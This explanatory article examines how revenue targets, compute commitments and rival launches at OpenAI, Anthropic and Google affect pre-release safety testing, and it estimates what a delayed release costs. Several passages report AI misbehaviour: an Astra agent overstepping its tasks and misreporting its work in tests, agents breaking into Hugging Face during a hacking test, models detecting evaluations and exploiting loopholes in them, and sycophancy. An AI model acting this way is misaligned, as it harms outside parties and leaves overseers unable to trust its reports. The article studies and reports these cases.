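# Commercial pressure on AI labs: how revenue targets for chatbots affect safety decisions

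## How chatbot companies earn money, and what safety work comes before a release

Commercial pressure on AI labs is the influence that a lab's need for revenue has on how it builds, tests and releases its models. The labs discussed here sell chatbots: OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Each chatbot runs on a model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to write, code and carry out tasks. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. The companies check these models for dangers before release, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. Checking takes time, staff and computing power that could otherwise go into products, so the need for revenue can conflict with safety. It is hard to judge how often this happens, and which one gives way, without knowing roughly how the companies earn money and what the checks involve.

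### Four sources of income

Subscriptions are the simplest source of revenue. An American ChatGPT user pays $8 a month for the Go plan, $20 for Plus and between $100 and $500 for Pro, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that collects data on private companies. Within a plan's limits, the price is the same however much the subscriber uses it, so the heaviest users are the least profitable. Employers also buy subscriptions for their staff, paying per user.

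Businesses and developers often pay by usage instead, measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text. In October 2026 OpenAI charged $2 for every million tokens a customer sent to its model GPT-6.1 Sol and $10 for every million the model wrote back. Its smaller GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents and 50 cents. A job with ten million tokens in and one million out would cost $30 on Sol and $1.50 on Luna. Coding agents, which let a model work through a long programming task by itself, use many tokens, and Anthropic has grown mainly on this kind of work. Sacra's profile of the company reports that customers who each brought in at least $100,000 made up 74% of its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026.

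Advertising is a newer and much smaller source of revenue. OpenAI shows ads to people on its free and Go plans, and in August 2026 those ads were earning money at a rate of about $1 billion a year.

Commissions on what users buy through a chatbot are so far mostly a plan. OpenAI announced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and set a 4% fee for merchants on the shopping platform Shopify. TechRadar's *What OpenAI's 4% checkout fee means for the future of commerce* compares this with the 8–15% Amazon takes. Hardly any merchants signed up. By March 2026 OpenAI had left payment to partner apps such as Instacart, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. It tried again that November with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent pay once the user approves the purchase, but the company does not plan to charge a transaction fee at first, according to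 UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents*.

### Two costs, and the price of a free user

Most of the spending goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity behind the models. Companies use it to research and train new models and to run finished models for users, which engineers call inference. Because every answer uses chip time, each question costs the company money, and hard questions cost more. An extra visitor to an ordinary website, by comparison, costs its owner almost nothing.

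Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million, and that training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion.

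Free users are a larger burden for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which leaves more than a billion who use it for free. Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion in 2026. OpenAI has reasons to keep serving free users, since some will subscribe later, advertisers will pay to reach others, and people in the habit of using ChatGPT are less likely to use a competitor. Until one of these benefits materializes, however, adding free users only raises the company's costs.

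Accountants treat spending on model training as research rather than as a cost of sales. On that basis, Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. But it has to keep paying for new models just to maintain that revenue. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites a disclosure in the prospectus that model versions less than six months old brought in over 80% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OnlyCFO recalculated the margin with half of research spending counted as a cost of sales, a share it admits is arbitrary, and got 55.5%. The 80% figure probably matters more for safety than the margin does, because most of the company's income two quarters later depends on new models that must go through testing before release.

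### Reading revenue figures

A company's recognised revenue is what accounting rules allow it to record for services it delivered in a given period. Its run rate, or annualised revenue, is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This is a projection that includes money the company has not yet earned.

OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualized revenue slightly differently. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by thirteen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by thirteen and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, according to a Reuters Breakingviews description quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The difference hardly matters, since thirteen times 28 days is 364, but both methods rely heavily on the assumption that the latest weeks will repeat for a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,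 by thezvi, gives Anthropic's revenue as $35 billion for the twelve months to 30 September 2026 and $16.8 billion for the last three of those months. Multiplying the quarter by four gives $67 billion, nearly double the revenue for the year. Both figures are accurate, but the larger one will turn out too low if growth continues and too high if customers who pay by usage cut back, which they can do much faster than subscribers with annual contracts.

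Sales through cloud companies add a second difficulty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell AI models to their own customers and keep part of the price. If a customer buys $100 of Claude this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as gross revenue and lists the reseller's cut as an expense (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). If a customer buys $100 of OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI records only its $20 share, or net revenue. American accounting rules permit either method, depending on which company controls the relationship with the client and is responsible for the product. However, The Decoder notes that OpenAI reports revenue before deducting the 20% it pays to Microsoft, so its reporting is not consistently net.

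It is uncertain how much this distorts the comparison. In September 2026, the reported run rates were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would lower its figure by only 6–10%. Anthropic's prospectus, published the following month, suggests a larger reduction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that fees to partners, including cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, an increase equal to about 17% of the period's $16.3 billion in revenue. Some of those fees may not be resellers' cuts, but even a 17% reduction would leave Anthropic at about $54 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI. In *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, Albergotti (2026) reported that gross accounting would raise OpenAI's April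 run rate by as much as $8 billion. He also warned that leaked figures hardly ever match what companies report once they go public.

A net loss can also be a poor measure of how a business is doing. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares. The notes rose because the company was worth more. The loss from running the business was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

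### One model on its way to release

Pre-release safety work is the testing, fixing and reviewing that a company does after training a new frontier model and before selling it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes this work as still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. The company will probably have a safety framework, its own written policy on which risks call for which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

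Capability tests usually come first. Staff test what the model could do if misused or acting on its own by asking it expert questions about pathogens, having it look for security holes on isolated computers, and giving it long tasks to finish without help. Once built, these tests run automatically and in parallel, and the main expense is compute, especially when one attempt takes the model hours. Writing new tests and interpreting the results takes skilled staff. A few studies also take time that more chips can't shorten. For example, to find out whether novices get further with the model than without it, researchers have to recruit people and wait while they try.

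Testers then try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. They disguise a forbidden request, break it into innocent-looking pieces, or play a distressed user over a long conversation. They also put the model in situations where it could cheat, lie or go beyond its task, to see what it does. Staff do most of this work, although companies now shift some of it to compute by using other models as attackers. Another week of testing may always turn up another fault, so in practice companies stop when the schedule requires it.

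Good safety test results have also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Staff then have to work out whether a model is safe or behaved safely only because it detected the test.

Outside testers, from a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or from a private evaluator, repeat some of this work. They need little of the developer's compute and only a few of its staff, but their testing takes calendar time. They cannot start in earnest until a nearly finished version exists, and they then need long enough with it to reach their own conclusions.

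If the tests reveal a danger, or cannot rule one out, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model further to refuse certain requests, add filters that screen questions and answers, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, or restrict who gets access. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Building safeguards takes staff and compute, and filters use more compute on every request after launch. Safeguards also block some customers' legitimate questions. The red team then has to test the model again with the safeguards in place, and if the model itself has changed, the company must also repeat some capability tests. These rounds of fixes and testing can delay a launch considerably.

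Meanwhile, staff write and check the system card, a public document describing the model's tests and known risks. This work uses almost no compute. The company chooses how much to disclose, and it has commercial reasons to withhold some information from competitors.

Finally, senior people compare the results with the safety framework and decide whether to release the model, release it with limits, postpone it or withhold it. The meeting itself costs little, and any expense comes from delaying the release. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after finding that the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline carried by ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans*. Companies can also make such decisions much earlier. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to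 The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

In practice, these steps overlap. Red-teamers start on early versions, and outside testers examine one version while engineers adjust the next. As a result, the released model may differ slightly from every version that was tested.

### Who gets hurt

Chatbots can harm their own users by inventing facts, giving bad medical advice, or showing what researchers call sycophancy, such as agreeing with a troubled person's delusions because agreement is pleasant. The company has a reason to care because these users are customers who can complain, leave or sue. However, harm that develops slowly may come from the same features that people enjoy.

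When people misuse a model, for example to commit fraud or break into a computer network, they get what they wanted and somebody else suffers. Companies can have a commercial incentive to tolerate misuse, because these users pay like anyone else. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That would be roughly $1.7–2.3 billion of the $33 billion it earned in nine months. The figure probably includes rival labs that trained their own models on Claude's answers, so it does not measure dangerous use, but it gives an idea of how much revenue strict enforcement could cost.

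A model can also act against its developers' intent when no user has asked for anything harmful. Anthropic listed this first among the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, warning investors of models "taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet escape human control altogether. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. This fell far short of a permanent escape, but it harmed an outside company before any release. Filters that catch criminals' requests do little against such behaviour, so a company can spend heavily on preventing misuse and still neglect the harm a model might do undirected.

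### Three grades of evidence

People who argue about commercial pressure often mix up claims of very different strength. The maker of the imaginary model depends on new models for most of its revenue, and a rival plans to launch next month. These facts give the company an incentive to hurry, but they don't show whether it did. Bengio and colleagues describe this sort of incentive when they write that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

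A decision is documented if something changed and a record shows that money or a rival was the reason. An internal message in which a manager gives outside testers one week instead of three because of a rival's launch would qualify. Launching the day before a competitor is not enough without such a record. It also matters who made the record, since Anthropic's account of its own delayed training run appears in a document meant to sell shares, and a former employee or an opponent in court has interests too.

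Neither of these shows a measured change in safety. That would require evidence that the model with one week of outside testing gives dangerous help, or oversteps its instructions, more often than it would have after three weeks. The two lost weeks might have turned up nothing, or the testers might have missed the fault anyway, since test results before release only loosely predict behaviour afterwards. Such evidence is hard to get because the natural comparison is with a release that never happened.

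## How revenue targets are set and what they commit a company to

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. By April 2025 it was projecting $129 billion for 2029. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, pointed out that revenue would have to double every year for five years, and called the projection a fantasy. OpenAI has since forecast even more, and has signed compute contracts that would require far more than its present revenue.

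A lab that loses money has to keep selling shares to pay for chips. Investors price those shares mostly by what they think the company will earn years from now, so a bold forecast supports a high valuation, which lets the company raise more money in exchange for a smaller stake. With that money, and the prospect of more, it can sign contracts for data centers that haven't been built yet. It then owes payments as the capacity becomes available, and it needs the revenue it forecast to cover them.

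OpenAI's latest funding round shows how much a company's valuation can depend on its revenue forecast. In December 2026 the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 36 times the roughly $35 billion in revenue it expected for the year. It told investors that revenue could triple to about $105 billion in 2027, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). The valuation is only about 12 times that figure, so investors who doubt the forecast have much less reason to pay the price.

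### OpenAI's forecasts and the shortfall of late 2026

OpenAI's revenue forecasts have mostly risen. Internal documents from 2024 forecast $100 billion in 2029, but in November 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could reach that in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Trillion-Dollar Questions Bubble to the Top for OpenAI*. The forecast for 2030 was then $200 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. By February 2026 it was over $280 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Ghaffary's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026). A company gains most from a high forecast when it is raising money, and OpenAI was then close to finishing the first part of a funding round that it expected to bring in more than $100 billion.

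Its spending plans at first moved the other way. In November 2025 Altman was defending $1.4 trillion of compute commitments over eight years. Three months later OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. The periods differ, but $1.4 trillion spread evenly would be about $875 billion over five years. Either the company had pushed much of the spending into the 2030s, or some of the commitments were less binding than the word "commitment" suggests.

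OpenAI's reported computing commitments have since risen again, to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. If OpenAI still owes nearly all of this, the bill averages more than $180 billion a year, about five times what it expects to earn in 2026. It could pay that in a year with $280 billion of revenue, but with $100 billion it would need investors to make up the difference.

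OpenAI's revenue grew quickly for most of 2026, rising about 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, although the company was still making steep operating losses. Growth then stalled, and the annualized run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The November figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies a goal of a little over $60 billion, or about $1 billion a month more than OpenAI was earning. To earn $105 billion in 2027 after starting the year at a $50 billion pace, OpenAI would have to finish it at about $160 billion, assuming revenue grows by the same number of dollars each month.

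People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the stall was largely caused by the weak debut of one model, GPT-6.2. For safety, this explanation is probably more important than the size of the gap. If one disappointing launch can put a company a fifth behind its target within two months, the pressure to catch up falls on the next launch. According to the same report, OpenAI plans to bring in new income through wider advertising and a new set of models for markets such as cybersecurity, where a model that escapes its limits or reaches the wrong customer can do a lot of damage.

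OpenAI expects its cash burn, the cash it spends beyond what it takes in, to reach $45 billion in 2026. NTV reports that this is about 80% more than the company predicted in February, and that OpenAI will burn another $40 billion in 2027. Investors have become harder to persuade. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reports that OpenAI first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then lowered its goal to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had raised only $11 billion of that.

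OpenAI still ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which, if it is all cash, would last nearly three years at the 2026 burn rate. A spokesman also pointed to fast growth in advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Why OpenAI's slowdown isn't as bad as it looks* made a respectable argument in April 2026 that a young company's present revenue hardly matters. OpenAI's run rate was then about $25 billion, and growth already looked slow. The article's view was that OpenAI should bring in more users and work out later how to earn money from them, but eight months later OpenAI's president told staff nearly the opposite.

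### The Brockman memo

On 3 December 2026, the day the Journal reported the shortfall, Greg Brockman told employees in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would be the company's north star (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) explains this as the present value of future sales, so a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. If the discount rate were 30% a year, $100 of revenue due in six months would count as about $88 today, and $100 due in two years as about $59.

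On a measure like this, the same product scores higher the sooner it goes on sale. If testing delays a launch by six months, the score reflects the lost 12% but not any accident the testing may have prevented, unless somebody estimates what that accident would have cost in sales.

Weekly active users, which OpenAI had long publicized, became a "proxy metric" that needs a second step to turn into revenue. Brockman said that if the same spending on marketing or compute would bring in more weekly users in one region but more expected revenue in another, staff should favor the revenue, according to Mint, which cites CNBC's reading of the memo. He called top-line revenue, meaning sales before any costs, the "most important business metric", but connected it with costs, since the less compute OpenAI needs for each task, the more it can put into work that earns money.

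Brockman also shortened the planning horizon. "Two years is an eternity in AI", he wrote, and most projects should aim for about six months. He made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development, and for frontier reasoning models, which he described as "the most important foundation of two-year revenue". Both exceptions eventually lead to sales, but much research on how to control future models does not, so managers who want to protect that research will have to appeal to other parts of the memo.

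OpenAI will sometimes build for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before it can offer the capability to everyone, and Brockman argued that their payments help make it cheaper later. The free and cheaper plans will stay. Releasing first to a limited number of paying customers could help with safety, because it gives the company time to notice faults before a billion people have access. It could also put the most capable agents into customers' computer systems early, where a fault does more harm than in a chat window.

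Brockman said little about the conflict between revenue and OpenAI's mission. He expected more scrutiny of the company's numbers once it sells shares to the public, and told employees to "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business" and resist those that "get in the way of the mission". He also said OpenAI would "thread safety and security through everything we do". An employee who wants to delay a launch could quote these lines, but they are harder to apply than his request that staff weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Staff can estimate that effect in a spreadsheet, but deciding whether a pressure gets in the way of the mission takes judgment, and the person judging may have a revenue goal to meet.

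On the same day, chief financial officer Sarah Friar said OpenAI would hold back a model that was too capable and not yet ready for release, and that the company had to be able to promise this in person to customers, regulators and governments, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. OpenAI has held back one Astra model. The memo, written by one of the people who run the company, is strong evidence of an incentive, but it does not show that anyone shortened a test because of that incentive.

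### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's forecasts have instead been too low. In 2025 it took in nearly $4.6 billion and lost more than $8 billion from operations, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That November it forecast revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026 and as much as $70 billion for 2028. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that it took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than double the forecast for the full year. Investors find it hard to dismiss an AI company's projections because even one that looks absurdly high can turn out too low.

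The prospectus, or S-1, shows that Anthropic's operating results are unsteady even as its revenue grows. In the second quarter of 2026 the company made its first operating profit, $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter revenue rose to $17.0 billion, slightly above the early figure of $16.8 billion, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

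Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competitors' price cuts may have contributed, since lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue between the two quarters.

The $5 billion of expensive short-term compute helps explain why even a cautious company signs long contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much customers will want. If it arranges too little, customers go to competitors, and if it arranges too much, revenue may not cover the bills. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario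 near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Under that plan, the contracts should force the company to hurry only if growth is unusually weak. However, Anthropic signed some of its biggest contracts, including those with Amazon and SpaceXAI, after he said this.

Anthropic's income is much less fixed than its costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many customers can leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic is offering discounts to companies that agree to minimum spending over several years, but for now it depends on customers choosing to return each month. Five customers brought in roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months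 of the year, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, so a safeguard that annoys one of them could be expensive. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to fall.

Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion under its contract with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, over terms running into 2029, according to the prospectus as quoted by Hindustan Times. The prospectus puts spending at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of third-quarter revenue. The Indian Express reports that all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure took the same share of revenue in the first half of the year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter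 level, this one supplier would take as large a share as all suppliers together did in the first half.

That comparison somewhat overstates the new burden, because the capacity has been arriving in stages and some of the cost may already be in the third-quarter figures. At $37 billion a year, the deal is one of Anthropic's most expensive contracts, but from 2027 the company can cancel it with 90 days' notice, for example if sales disappoint.

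### Adding up the commitments

Journalists have published very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the estimates are not interchangeable because they use different filings and count different kinds of contract. The lowest estimate, in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), covers only the minimum payments to three companies.

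| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), which Anthropic owes even if it leaves the capacity unused | Sean |
| About $450 billion | Cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years, most of them non-cancelable | thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal |
| At least $518 billion | Cloud, computing and infrastructure spending over a decade, from a confidential draft of the prospectus; Anthropic owes about 80% regardless of use or cannot cancel it | IBTimes UK, citing Reuters |
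| Up to $807 billion | The compute and infrastructure contracts in the October prospectus, including ones that Anthropic can cancel | Muppidi and Hirsch |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, in its amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

The largest total is the most complete, but the payments stretch to 2045, and much of the money is paid only when suppliers deliver, which they may not always do. Anthropic warned investors that some partners might not find the funding to buy chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

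The payment schedule is more useful than the total for judging commercial pressure. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four ($68 billion). The company expects another $381 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Tom's Hardware calculates a similar average, $103 billion a year, for the five largest contracts once suppliers deliver them in full.

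If compute keeps taking 55% of revenue, a $117 billion bill requires about $213 billion in annual revenue, roughly three times the present pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Tripling is plausible, since the company's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. But the article also considers that demand for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its other products may be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay.

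At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its stock market debut in November raised another $81 billion. Together these would cover its commitments for the next twelve months three times over. Anthropic could therefore afford a few slow quarters, including any caused by its own safety decisions. Several slow years would be harder to afford, because most of the bills due before 2031 come after 2027.

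Some of the money that investors put into AI labs comes back to them as payment for compute. Amazon and Google put billions of dollars into Anthropic, which now owes them at least $231 billion for compute. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, one of its main investors. As both investors and suppliers, these companies have two reasons to want the forecasts to come true. Companies further away also depend on the forecasts. Shares in the Japanese investor SoftBank fell by as much as 10% when the Journal reported OpenAI's shortfall.

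### Companies with other income

Google and Meta also develop advanced models, but both had very profitable advertising businesses before they had chatbots. Mediafax's *ChatGPT în Criză?* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI has to raise money almost constantly to survive, whereas Google and other large technology companies can pay for their AI investments out of revenue. Google could still pay for its chips after a bad quarter for Gemini, although its shareholders would be disappointed.

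Even Google's existing profits do not cover all of its AI spending. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. Google and Meta also still want to win customers from rivals. But they depend much less on any one AI sales forecast than OpenAI and Anthropic do, which makes them a useful comparison. If compute contracts were the main reason labs hurry, we would expect Google and Meta to test their models for longer than the other two.

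## What a delayed release costs, and how rivals' launches change plans

Compute contracts and customers' demand for new models both give labs reason to hurry. Reuters journalists Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage, and therefore revenue, and that a lab must launch them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" to stay among the leaders. "Overlapping" presumably means that Anthropic starts building the next model while it is still testing the current one, so a long delay to the current model can tie up staff and chips that the next one needs.

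Anthropic has accepted at least one delay. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had paused training for more than a month to make its next flagship harder to steal, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. But it also kept up its release schedule. In September 2026 it launched a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay in favor of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

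### How launches show up in revenue

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 roughly followed the reputation of its models. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that its monthly growth fell from 88% in February, when its coding agent was taking off, to 4% in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). thezvi blames the slow third quarter partly on three Opus models in a row that people disliked, and on an impressive rival, OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also cited seasonal effects, which are unusual in a company growing this fast. Price cuts probably contributed too.

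OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, so it was on sale for only the last two weeks of that month. Its mixed reception can hardly explain the stall in the six weeks before its release. OpenAI also mistakenly undercharged most users for the new models at first, which may have held down revenue regardless of the models' quality.

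Two other events may help explain October. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and reviewers and developers liked it much better than its predecessors. OpenAI also had one product fewer than planned, because it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to go into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex that month, for overstepping its tasks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes how the model also misreported its own work in tests. The people who explained the flat sales to the Wall Street Journal blamed GPT-6.2 rather than the missing product, so the link between Astra and the sales is only a guess from the timing.

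### What a month costs

A simple estimate of the cost of a late release adds two losses:

cost of delay = (extra yearly revenue from the model × months late ÷ 12) + revenue from customers lost for good

Suppose a successful new model would have closed OpenAI's shortfall by lifting its run rate from $50 billion to the target of roughly $62.5 billion. The model would then bring in an extra $12.5 billion a year, so each month of delay would cost about $1 billion, not counting revenue lost from customers who left.

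OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 averages $3.75 billion a month. A month's delay costs about eight days of that, which is less than 1% of what the company has on its balance sheet. The loss of cash could be smaller than the loss of revenue, because OpenAI would answer fewer questions from users and could use the spare chips for research. If it had already rented extra chips for the launch and had no other use for them, it would save almost nothing.

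The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| The model adds $12.5 billion a year, comes out one month late, and no customers leave | $1.0 billion |
| The same, but the model adds only half as much revenue | $0.5 billion |
| The same as the first row, but three months late | $3.1 billion |
| One month late, and customers worth 2% of existing revenue leave, counting one year of their spending | $2.0 billion |
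| One month late, and customers worth 5% of existing revenue leave, counting two years of their spending | $6.0 billion |
| The model adds no revenue, and no customers leave | Nothing |

The last row is close to what OpenAI got from GPT-6.2 in its first two weeks. If those weeks are representative, postponing that model by a month would have cost very little, and might have been profitable if engineers had used the time to improve it. But managers must decide before they know how customers will react. If they think a model has an even chance of succeeding, they should expect a month's delay to cost about $0.5 billion rather than $1 billion.

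Losing customers can easily cost a lab more than the month's delay itself. If OpenAI lost just 2% or so of its existing revenue for a year, the cost of the delay would double. This is probably why managers worry more about a rival's launch than about missing their own release date.

A rival's launch can also shorten the time in which a new model earns extra money. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, estimates that a frontier model stays in the lead for 41 days on average. If the extra revenue lasted only that long, it would total about $1.4 billion for the model in the example. If the model came out 30 days late and the rival's launch date didn't change, it would lead for only 11 days and earn about $0.4 billion extra. The loss is still about $1 billion, but that is now nearly three-quarters of the possible extra revenue. The team responsible for the launch may therefore feel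 that a month's delay loses most of the product's value, even though the company as a whole can afford it.

OpenAI's revenue shortfall gives a rough upper limit on what cancelling the Astra model had cost by the end of November. If the company had expected its run rate to climb steadily from $50 billion to $62.5 billion over October and November, it earned about $1 billion less than planned in those two months. The cancellation probably caused only part of that shortfall. Even the full $1 billion, though a lot of money to give up for safety, did not threaten the company.

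These figures leave out what the company gains from waiting. A month of testing with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $10 billion accident would roughly pay for itself if the company bore the accident's cost. But much of the harm from misuse and runaway agents falls on outsiders, so the developer has a financial reason to release sooner than would be best for everyone.

### Two "code reds"

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google declared an internal "code red" emergency. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw a threat to the company's dominance in search, according to Dr. Web's *OpenAI ruft den Notstand aus*. A rival's popular product alarmed Google even though Google was not relying on chatbot sales to pay for its chips. This suggests that labs would feel some pressure to hurry even without huge compute contracts.

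Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's model on several industry benchmarks. Gemini's monthly users had already grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that improving ChatGPT was a "code red", the highest of the company's three levels of urgency. Jacobs (2025) reports in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and to handle a wider range of questions. He encouraged temporary transfers to the ChatGPT teams and set up a daily call for the people in charge of the work.

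To make room for this, OpenAI postponed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Dr. Web's *OpenAI in der Krise* adds that the company froze side projects, including its video generator Sora, for eight weeks. The article also describes an internal dispute in which Friar and the head of products, Fidji Simo, wanted more resources for ChatGPT, while researchers wanted to work on reasoning models and other long-term projects that might not improve the everyday product. Altman sided with Friar and Simo.

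Reports about the memo describe changes to products and staffing, but no change to safety tests, reviews or the rules for approving a release. Altman also told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week. OpenAI must have trained that model, and had probably done most of the testing, before he declared the emergency. The emergency could still have left less time for final tests and fixes. There is good evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities, but not that it led the company to test less.

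The improvements Altman asked for could affect safety even if every test stayed the same. Jacobs reports that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse fewer questions. Many refusals are pointless, but some are safeguards, and a team in a hurry may find it easier to reduce both than to tell them apart. Altman also called for better use of "user signals". OpenAI had trained its earlier model GPT-4o heavily on user feedback, and the resulting chatbot told people what they wanted to hear. Postponing the health and shopping agents, however, meant that OpenAI had fewer risky new products to check at once.

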